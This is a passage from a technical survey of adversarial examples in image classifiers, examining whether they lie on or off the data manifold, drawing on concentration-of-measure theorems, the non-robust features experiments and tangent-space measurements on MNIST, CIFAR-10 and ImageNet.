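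Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million distinct points. The network then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error. They attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every gradient step, so the point stays on its own sphere and keeps its true label.

On the inner sphere, this attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors lie exactly on the manifold, so every version of the claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold is false for these errors.

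The argument that training leaves a classifier unconstrained also applies on the manifold itself. In 500 dimensions, even 25 million training points leave the inner sphere almost empty, and a random point on it is typically about 1.2 away from the nearest training point. The labels therefore don't constrain the network in large regions of the manifold.

Gilmer and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through the input space. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary ran close to the ideal circle midway between the spheres. They then ran the attack for all 1,000 steps, to find the worst errors rather than the nearest. In a slice containing one direction found this way, the boundary bulged so far that the network confidently assigned some points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere. In a slice along two such directions, it misclassified the entire outer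 circle. Regions like these take up so little of the sphere that none of 20 million random points fell in one.

The result depended on the dimension. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10, the PGD attack eventually stopped finding errors in every dimension below 100. In 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7, roughly four times the distance in 500 dimensions. PGD may miss errors, so a failed search does not prove that there are none.

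### Wrong coefficients that cancel

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still have errors nearby. Its hidden units square their inputs, and its output is a scaled sum of the squares plus a constant. If we rotate the coordinates suitably and call the new ones z, the score takes the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

and the network assigns points with a positive score to the outer sphere. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squeezed by different amounts along its axes. It separates the two spheres perfectly if and only if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If α₁ is greater than 1, for example, the point (1, 0, …, 0) on the inner sphere has a positive score, which is an error.

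A random point is unlikely to be near the end of an axis. On the inner sphere, its squared coordinates average 1/500, so its score is close to the average coefficient minus 1. Coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small, so only the average has to be right.

Suppose 250 coefficients are 0.5 and the other 250 are 1.1. All 500 are outside the permitted range, but their average is 0.8. By a normal approximation, the error rate is below one in 10¹⁸ on either sphere. A point on the inner sphere is misclassified only if the coordinates with the larger coefficient hold more than five-sixths of its squared length. They hold about half at a typical point, and an attacker can push that share past five-sixths by moving the point a distance of only about 0.36.

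Training produced networks of this kind. With a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at no more than about one in 100 billion. Yet well over half of its coefficients were wrong. In another run, they started the network with correct coefficients. Training then lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. The loss averages over typical points, for which individual coefficients hardly matter.

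The same network, trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, learned values in the right range for all 500 coefficients and had no adversarial examples. High dimension therefore does not force a classifier to make errors on the spheres, though it makes errors easy to overlook and determines how close they are.

### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere. The mean distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Scattered errors would be close to every point, so gathering them in one place puts them farther away on average. The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, which is related to the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest boundary. By this inequality, the region within a distance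 t of the errors is smallest when the errors form a cap. Since this is true for every t, a cap also gives the greatest mean distance.

It remains to find where the cap begins. The n squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so they average 1/n. In high dimensions, a single coordinate is very nearly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds a fraction μ of the sphere therefore begins at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. Most points have heights close to 0, so the mean distance d from a random point to the nearest error satisfies approximately

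d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

With an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is 2.33, so the mean distance is at most 0.33 in 50 dimensions and 0.10 in 500. Greater accuracy raises this limit only slowly. Doubling it in 500 dimensions would require reducing the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million, a factor of about 6,000.

The bound holds for every classifier, but a given network's errors could be much closer than the bound. Gilmer and colleagues therefore trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets of five sizes. They measured the error rate and the mean distance to an error at various points during training. For all three designs, the distance was close to the bound, so the errors were about as far away as the error rate allowed. They left out networks whose errors had become too rare to count. The first network, which made no errors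 on 20 million points, had a mean distance of 0.18, somewhat below the 0.23 that the bound would allow at an error rate of one in ten million.

On this dataset, the only way to move errors substantially farther from the data points is to make fewer errors. Explaining why almost every point has an error nearby therefore reduces to explaining why the model makes any errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues also infer that adversarial examples have no distinguishing feature that could be used to detect them.

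### Theorems for other distributions

This bound follows from a property of the sphere called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies within a short distance of any set that holds a substantial share of it. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that this property implies such a bound whatever the shape of the space.

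Let c(b) be the largest fraction of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half the probability. Suppose a classifier's error rate is greater than c(b), and let S be the set of inputs farther than b from any error. Every error then lies farther than b from S, so if S held at least half the probability, the error rate could be at most c(b). Since the error rate is higher than that, S holds less than half the probability, and more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. By the definition of c, all but at most a fraction c(b′) of inputs lie within b′ of that half, and therefore within b + b′ of an error.

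For spheres, cubes and normal distributions, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1, c(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂. The necessary perturbation therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The general argument gives slightly looser bounds than the cap calculation. On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, with a 1% error rate, it shows that half the points are within 0.13 of an error and 99% are within 0.26, while the cap calculation gives 0.10 and 0.21.

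Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption about how the data arise instead. They supposed that a smooth generator turns a list of d independent normal variables, the latent vector, into an image. The set of images it can produce plays the part of the data manifold. If moving the latent vector by one unit moves the image by at most L, and the classifier assigns no more than half the images to any class, then the fraction of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

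1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²).

For η = 2L this is 83%. The changed images also come from the generator, so they are on the manifold. If images have the same average norm as latent vectors, about √d, then 2L is small by comparison when d is large and the generator is smooth.

The theorem also applies to transfer, which the off-manifold view has the most trouble explaining. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images, the fraction of images for which a single small perturbation changes both classifiers' labels is at least the expression above minus 2δ. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so under these assumptions they must share perturbations, even if their random initial weights are unrelated.

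Unlike the sphere bound, Fawzi and colleagues' theorem covers any change in the predicted label, whether or not the new label is wrong. It therefore applies even to a perfect classifier, whose prediction changes only where the true class does. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if natural images came from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, small perturbations would also fool people. So if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images do not come from such a generator, and the theorem does not apply to these images.

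They also proved that any classifier can be modified so that leaving the manifold at most halves the perturbation an attacker needs. The modified classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x to a point x′ that gets a different label, and let x* be the generator's image nearest to x′. The modified classifier gives x* the same label as x′, so x* is an adversarial example on the manifold. Since x* is at least as close to x′ as x is, the distance from x to x* is at most twice the distance from x to x′.

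Existing networks fell far short of this ideal. On CIFAR-10, using a generator with 100 latent variables, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that every classifier must change its label within 10% of the image's length for a quarter of the images. For an ordinary wide residual network, a type of deep convolutional network, the corresponding distance was 0.59% when attacks were confined to the generator's images, which approximate the manifold, and 0.02% when they were unrestricted. The errors on the approximate manifold were therefore about 17 times closer than the theorem's limit, and unrestricted attacks found errors about 30 times closer still. For an adversarially trained network, unrestricted attacks found errors only about four times closer than attacks confined to the generator's images.

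### How spread out the data must be

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dispensed with the generator and assumed only that each class is spread out. Let the pixels range from 0 to 1, so that images fill a cube, and let U be the highest density a class reaches anywhere, where 1 is the density of an even spread over the whole cube. As *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* restates their theorem, if a classifier assigns less than half the cube to the class, then a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε with probability at least

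1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

When U is 1, a distance of 1 is enough for more than 99% of images, although the diagonal of the cube is about 55 for CIFAR-10. But the guarantee weakens as U grows. At ε = 1.74, the L2 length of a standard-sized perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is positive only if U is below about 150,000. A class that filled a smaller cube evenly would meet this condition only if every pixel used at least 99.6% of its range, and photographs of cats or ships are far less spread out than that.

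If the images lie exactly on a manifold of lower dimension, U is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues reply that the theorem can be applied to a thickened manifold, made by adding a little random noise to every pixel. But most images in that thickened set are off the original manifold, so the result no longer concerns errors on the original manifold.

They also showed that more pixels do not necessarily make robustness harder to achieve. If each pixel of a digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the number of dimensions grows, but the best robustness possible for any classifier stays the same relative to the image's length. U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attack and the norm.

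Later work examined classes that are not spread out. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension n. One can see why by taking the images of a class that are safe from perturbations of size ε and enlarging that set by ε. If all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 and the enlarged set still fits inside the ball, the safe set can fill at most a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball. For ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, that is about 4 in 10¹⁴. A small volume does not guarantee robustness, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

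*The Role of Input Dimensionality* tests this on photographs reduced to several resolutions, which changes the number of dimensions but not the content. As resolution rose, the volume occupied by each class shrank exponentially, contrary to what most of the inevitability theorems assume. Yet attacks on trained networks became easier, as those theorems predict. Concentration of the image classes therefore cannot fully explain why attacks become easier at higher resolution.

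The assumptions certainly do hold for random noise that the experimenter adds. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions to relate the error rate in noise to the distance of errors. If normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of a photograph, and a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. The noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 55σ, roughly 24 times as far. This result requires no assumption about natural images, but it describes noisy copies, which are almost certainly off the manifold.

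### Are real images concentrated?

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether anything like the sphere bound could hold for handwritten digits. A single set that contains 1% of the digits but lies far from most of the others would rule it out, even if the set is not the error set of any actual network. They found the direction in pixel space along which MNIST digits vary most, and made a flat cut across it so that 1% of the training digits lay beyond the cut. The set beyond the cut also contained 1% of new digits, and the mean distance from the new digits to that set was 6.59.

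An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the mean distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. A set of errors of similar size could be about five times farther away. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated mean distance of 5.0. On digits, unlike on the spheres, a network can become far more robust without making fewer errors.

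The difference is that a sphere looks the same in every direction, while digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the isoperimetric inequality to normal distributions that are stretched in this way. For the L2 norm, an error set of size μ grows to at least

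Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

when enlarged by ε, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and σ is the standard deviation along the direction of greatest variation. The number of dimensions does not appear. An error set that holds 1% of the data can begin 2.33σ from the centre, however many other directions there are.

Errors along a direction in which the data vary little can be much closer. Gilmer and colleagues made a cut across one such direction with only 0.01% of the digits beyond it, but the mean distance to the cut was 0.084. The inequality therefore does not explain why trained networks have errors in the close directions rather than the distant ones. Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting addresses that question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, likewise says that the sphere bound is "likely not by itself" an explanation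 of practical adversarial examples.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a general way to estimate concentration from a sample of images. The method searches for a set that contains a given fraction of the images and grows as little as possible when expanded to include every point within the attack's size limit. For CIFAR-10 and an L∞ limit of 8/255, it found a set that grew from 5.9% to 18.1% of test images. A set that started with slightly more than 12.7% of the images, the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network, grew to 29%, whereas attacks on the network itself succeeded 53% of the time.

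Any such set gives only an upper limit on how much growth is unavoidable, because a better search may find one that grows less. Prescott and colleagues found better sets by searching only among those with a flat boundary. They first checked the method on normally distributed data in 784 dimensions, where theory shows that a set covering 50% must grow to at least 84.13%. Their search found a set that grew to 84.18%, while every set the earlier method found grew to cover all the points. On CIFAR-10, their best set grew only from 5.2% to 6.3% at the same limit of 8/255, so concentration makes at most about one additional percentage point of errors unavoidable there. They concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the image datasets they tested.

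But it might be impossible to train a classifier that made errors on exactly such a set. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that the search ignores labels and can put all the errors on images that any reasonable classifier would get right. Real networks tend to fail on ambiguous images, so they restricted the search to sets about as ambiguous as the errors of the best networks. They measured ambiguity from the labels that several people had given each CIFAR-10 test image.

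Their estimates make it possible to break down the failures of the best adversarially trained network of the time, which classified 66% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks of size up to 8/255. Of the 34 percentage points of failures, about 8 were images it misclassified without any attack. Concentration alone could account for about 2 more, since the estimated upper limit on accuracy under attack was 90% for a classifier with that error rate. Requiring the errors to fall on ambiguous images lowered the limit to 82%, which accounts for another 8. The other 16 points, nearly half of the failures, need a different explanation.

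## The case that perturbations use real patterns in the data

The failures that concentration cannot explain might occur because classifiers correctly learn real patterns in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that natural images contain patterns that predict the label well, although people cannot see them and a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over these patterns. An attacker then reverses whichever patterns require the smallest change to the image.

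### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function f from images to numbers a feature, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over natural images. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

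A useful feature that fails this test is a useful non-robust feature.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" analyzes two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier returns the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are 1 and 40. Together they classify 98.7% of inputs correctly, compared with 84.1% for the first coordinate alone. But adding the second coordinate reduces the distance from each class mean to the boundary from 1 to 0.125.

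This boundary tilts towards a low-variance direction, as in Tanay and Griffin's account. They attributed the tilt to overfitting, but here the tilted boundary is the best one possible, and more data would not straighten it. The perturbed point also stays among the natural data, since its second coordinate moves from 0.1 to about −0.025, an ordinary value for the other class.

However, the formal definition is too broad to settle the manifold question. In the two-dimensional example with all data on the line x₂ = 0, the function x₁ + 10x₂ counts as a useful non-robust feature because it predicts the label perfectly but a small perturbation reverses its prediction. Its usefulness comes entirely from x₁, while nearly all its fragility comes from x₂, which never varies in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that every robust feature has a non-robust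 counterpart with the same values on all natural data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their main experiment rules them out as an explanation.

### Training on wrong labels

For that experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to perturb each training image until the network assigned it to a chosen target class. The perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, so the images looked unchanged. They then relabelled each image with its target class, trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

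In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was relabeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of animals in nine groups, with an L2 limit of 3. The table gives accuracy on clean images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
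| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

In the next-class version, the visible content of each training image is paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from that content would call clean cats deer. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave clean images this shifted label only 16.2% of the time and the correct label 43.7% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, the new network trained on those images gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct label 5.8% of the time. Small perturbations rarely change an adversarially trained network's answer, so perturbations made against it add little information about the target class to the images.

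The mixed feature x₁ + 10x₂ would not produce the next-class result. An attack of length 0.2 moves (1, 0) to about (0.98, −0.2), which is then labeled "negative", and (−1, 0) to about (−0.98, 0.2), which is then labeled "positive". A classifier that separates the two perturbed points with a line midway between them gets both clean points wrong, because (1, 0) falls on the negative side and (−1, 0) on the positive side.

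The random-target result is weaker evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that a perturbation towards "cat" also makes the visible features slightly more cat-like. With random targets, nothing else visible correlates with the new label, so a network can learn from that slight change. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features of the random-target images, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images. When trained on the next-class images instead, the classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

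Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. It may be copying features, but this would make it accurate on clean images only if those features were useful there.

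Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026) repeated the random-target version on five sets of medical images. Accuracy on clean images was 59% for a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% for a two-class pneumonia set. Some of this accuracy could come from the leakage that Goh found. They also found that adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 89% to 76%. When they blurred, compressed or otherwise corrupted the images, the adversarially trained network was more accurate (46% against 25%).

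Non-robust features may also cause mistakes without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially trained networks outperform standard ones, and attributes the difference to these features. Because the images are unmodified, the standard networks' errors on them would be on the manifold by any definition.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They altered the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It classified 22% of images correctly under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5, while a network trained on the original images got none right. Changing only the data therefore made the network more robust, though less so than adversarial training, which reached 71%. This supports the claim that part of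 the cause of adversarial vulnerability is in the data.

### What the result implies about the manifold

If every perturbation lay in directions along which natural images never vary, the new network could use those directions to fit its wrongly labelled training images, but not to classify clean images. This would happen with the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues studied, so those weights cannot explain why the wrong-label experiment works. This suggests that clean images do vary along the perturbations, in a way that predicts their labels.

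This may require only a small part of the perturbation to be tangent to the manifold. Suppose a fragile pattern has an average value of 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in another. Reversing it means moving an image by 0.1 along one tangent direction. In a perturbation of length 0.5, that movement accounts for 0.1²/0.5², or 4%, of the squared length. The other 96% can be normal to the manifold, and the new network can still learn from the fully reversed pattern. If the manifold has 20 dimensions, a random perturbation has on average about 0.7% of its squared length in tangent directions. An adversarial perturbation could therefore have about six times the tangent share of a random one and still point almost entirely off the manifold.

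The experiment also does not show which part of the perturbation fooled the original network. The tangent part might have, or the normal part might have, with the tangent part present only because the gradient has components in both directions. Nakkiran illustrates the gradient as an on-manifold "feature component" plus an off-manifold "random component". Finding the cause would require removing each part in turn and testing the original network again.

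The manifold's curvature weakens the inference further, because a direction that is normal to the manifold at one image may be tangent to it at another. The new network learns from tens of thousands of perturbed images, so the experiment could work even if no perturbation was partly tangent to the manifold at its own image.

### A geometric reading of the same experiment

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* explains the result with perturbations entirely perpendicular to the image manifold. It holds that the decision boundary runs just above and below the manifold. Suppose images of cats and guacamole lie on a flat sheet at height 0, and a network classifies points above its boundary as "cat" and points below it as "guacamole". The boundary passes under the cats at height −ε and over the guacamole at height ε. The attack pushes the cats down to −2ε and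 the guacamole up to 2ε, and the experimenter swaps their labels.

The new network's boundary must pass above the lowered cats, which are labeled "guacamole", and below the raised guacamole. If it again passes at a distance ε from each training image, it runs at −ε where the cats were and at ε where the guacamole was, just as the original boundary did. Clean cats, at height 0, are above it and get the correct label. Clean images all have the same height, but the network can still classify them because the height of its boundary depends on position along the sheet.

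Success in the wrong-label experiment does not strictly prove that perturbations have a component tangent to the manifold. But the geometric explanation works only if the boundary stops in the right place during training, and the training labels do not guarantee that. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the perturbed images, but every clean image would lie exactly on it. A vertical boundary between the two groups would separate them too, but would give every clean image the wrong label. The explanation therefore depends on the dimpled manifold model's claim that the boundary first clings to the manifold and then forms shallow dimples. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* presents this explanation as an alternative that does not necessarily contradict the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

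### Perturbations without shared features

Nakkiran showed that adversarial perturbations don't have to contain features that other networks can use. He constructed perturbations that made a CIFAR-10 network choose the target class 98.6% of the time, within an L∞ limit of 8/255. They produced the same wrong class in a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, while ordinary PGD perturbations did so 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the next-class experiment with the new perturbations, the trained network classified 2.5% of clean images correctly, against 23.7% with ordinary PGD. It had learned the visible features instead, and gave 75.9% of clean images the shifted label.

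Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when he trained a deep network until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting caused the errors in this case.

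Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example uses real features. They argued that correcting overfitting and similar faults will not be enough while networks also learn useful but fragile features.

Later work suggests that larger perturbations are more likely to use real features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output, relative to the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. Many of the smallest successful perturbations barely affected the copies, while most larger ones affected them strongly. Crawford and colleagues interpret a small effect as a sign that the perturbation exploits a flaw in one network and a large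 effect as a sign that it uses a real feature, with a continuum between them.

Ordinary PGD perturbations also survived changes to the image better than those made with Nakkiran's method. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, images with PGD perturbations kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Images perturbed with Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% went back to their true class.

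*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests how perturbations could use real features without resembling natural variation. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Natural inputs activate few features at a time, so the overlaps rarely matter. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, whose small effects on a target feature add up. The perturbation would then combine real features in a way that natural images do not.

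In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally meant greater vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a network for photographs, they had only indirect evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition, and they could not change superposition to test its effect on robustness.

### Transfer between models

Perturbations made against one network often fool another. Shared features would explain this, because two networks that learn the same task from similar data should find many of the same useful patterns, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns would affect both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's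 adversarial examples when they were trained normally. Five architectures is a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, because they hardly transfer and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing useful.

Shared features are not the only possible explanation. In 2023, Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proposed a model in which off-manifold perturbations transfer. A network's score is the product of two functions. One gives the class of natural images, and the other is

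φ(x) = (r − d(x)) / (r + d(x)),

where d(x) is the distance from x to the manifold's shape as the network has learned it. Since φ is negative whenever d(x) is greater than r, the predicted class flips there. If two networks have the same φ, they flip at the same distance, and Chen and Liu prove that adversarial examples for one then fool the other around any image in the regions where the first network has learned a class. This holds even if the first network has learned the wrong class there.

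Whether off-manifold adversarial examples exist depends on the manifold's curvature. Where the manifold bends sharply, moving an input away from one part can bring it closer to another, so there may be no nearby point farther than r from every part of the manifold. Chen and Liu prove that every natural image has an off-manifold adversarial example if r is smaller than the distance one can thicken the manifold before lines perpendicular to it cross.

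The proof shows that transfer alone does not establish that the networks share on-manifold features. It also complicates the measurements by Crawford and colleagues, who infer from effects on other networks that perturbations use real features. But Chen and Liu assume that the two networks learn the same φ and do not show that training produces it.

Attacks aimed at a particular class are also hard to explain with this model. Chen and Liu's theorems about transfer cover two classes. Their definition for more classes multiplies every class's score by the same φ, so when φ is negative, the prediction becomes the class that had the lowest score, regardless of which class the attacker chose. Yet over half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD perturbations made another network predict the chosen class. Shared patterns associated with particular classes explain this result more easily.

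If the shared part of a perturbation runs along the manifold, keeping perturbations close to it should improve transfer. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) reports that the average success rate against twelve other networks rose from 22.5% to 39.3% across 16 combinations of attack methods. Much of this gain came from a separate change to the attack's starting point. With plain PGD, the step meant to keep images near the manifold, used alone, raised success only from 15.2% to 20.2%.

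That step is ordinary image resizing by default, and Liu and colleagues do not use it to measure an image's distance from the manifold. Resizing removes fine detail, some of which may matter only to the network under attack, so it could improve transfer even if it doesn't bring the image closer to natural ones. Some generative models trained on natural images, which should approximate the manifold better, raised success by another four or five percentage points.

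## Do measured perturbations leave the manifold more than random ones?

Nearly every small change moves an image off the manifold, so how far an adversarial perturbation moves it means little unless compared with a random perturbation of equal size. Several groups have measured this distance for adversarial perturbations, but fewer have made the comparison.

### A manifold known exactly

Stutz and colleagues built an artificial dataset, FONTS, so that they knew its manifold exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them to make 28 × 28 pixel images. Six numbers determine each transformation: two for the shift, two for the shear, one for the scale and one for the rotation. The images of one letter in one typeface therefore form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

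Stutz and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with PGD, stopping as soon as the predicted label changed. To project an adversarial example onto the manifold, they kept the letter and typeface of the original image and used gradient descent to find the six numbers that produced the image closest to the adversarial one. In almost all of 4,377 cases, that closest image was the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, and they concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost perpendicularly.

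A random perturbation would also end up almost its full length from the surface. On average, the six tangent directions, out of 784, account for 0.8% of its squared length, so its distance from the surface is 99.6% of its length. A perturbation with ten times that tangent share would still be 96% of its length away. Stutz and colleagues give no figure for random perturbations, and distance alone would barely distinguish them from adversarial ones.

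Stutz and colleagues supplied the correct letter to the projection, so it could only end on an image of that letter. That it turns a misclassified image back into a correctly classified one therefore doesn't test whether leaving the manifold causes the misclassification.

The exact manifold is unknown for EMNIST, an extension of MNIST that includes handwritten letters. Stutz and colleagues approximated it around each image with the flat subspace spanned by the directions to the 50 nearest neighbours. Again, the part of the perturbation outside the subspace was about as long as the whole perturbation. For a random perturbation, that part would be 97% of the length. Adversarial examples from a search confined to a learned manifold were closer to the subspace, so the method can pick up movement along the manifold. It could not be used to detect adversarial examples, because it requires the original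 image as well as the altered one.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect perpendicular perturbations. If the expected loss is constant on the manifold around an image, its gradient has no component along the manifold, so a gradient attack moves the image perpendicular to it. The assumption of constant loss is the weak step, because the loss around a confidently classified image is nearly flat in every direction, and the gradient's direction depends on the relative sizes of the small slopes that remain.

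A classifier's high accuracy does not determine whether its adversarial perturbations leave the manifold more than random ones do. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt and colleagues construct a classification problem that a classifier solves with no test errors, even though its gradient is tangent to the manifold at nearly half of the points and perpendicular to it at nearly half.

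### A baseline for random directions

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* supplies the missing comparison. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers, called its code, and then reconstructs the image from them. They encoded a test image, changed each of the k numbers slightly in turn, and decoded the results. The k differences from the original reconstruction span an approximate tangent space. They then projected the adversarial perturbation d onto this space and computed

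R = ‖d‖ / ‖d_T‖,

where d_T is the tangent part. A large R means a nearly perpendicular perturbation.

On average, the squared length of a random vector is spread evenly over all n axes, whichever way they point. If the first k axes span the tangent space, they hold a fraction k/n of the squared length, so R is about √(n/k) for random perturbations.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
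| Ambient dimension n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Autoencoder dimension k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| R for random perturbations | 7.0 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| R for adversarial perturbations | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Tangent share of squared length, random | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Tangent share of squared length, adversarial | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |

Adversarial perturbations make angles of 74 to 80 degrees with the tangent space, and random perturbations make angles of 78 to 82 degrees. Both are nearly perpendicular to it, mostly because the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial perturbations lie closer to the tangent space than random ones do. They point off the manifold more than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and the difference there is slight.

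Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can separate the digits well, but that doesn't explain the ImageNet results. The photographs are also a narrow sample, since the CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder covered only goldfish and white sharks.

### What the tangent part contributes

Even if a perturbation is no more perpendicular to the manifold than a random one, its effect could still come mainly from the part normal to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues tested this by adding only the tangent part to an image and measuring how much the wrong class's score rose relative to the right class's. The tangent part produced 8% of the whole perturbation's effect on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. In the examples they show, the normal part alone almost changes the label. They conclude that the networks responded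 mainly to the off-manifold part.

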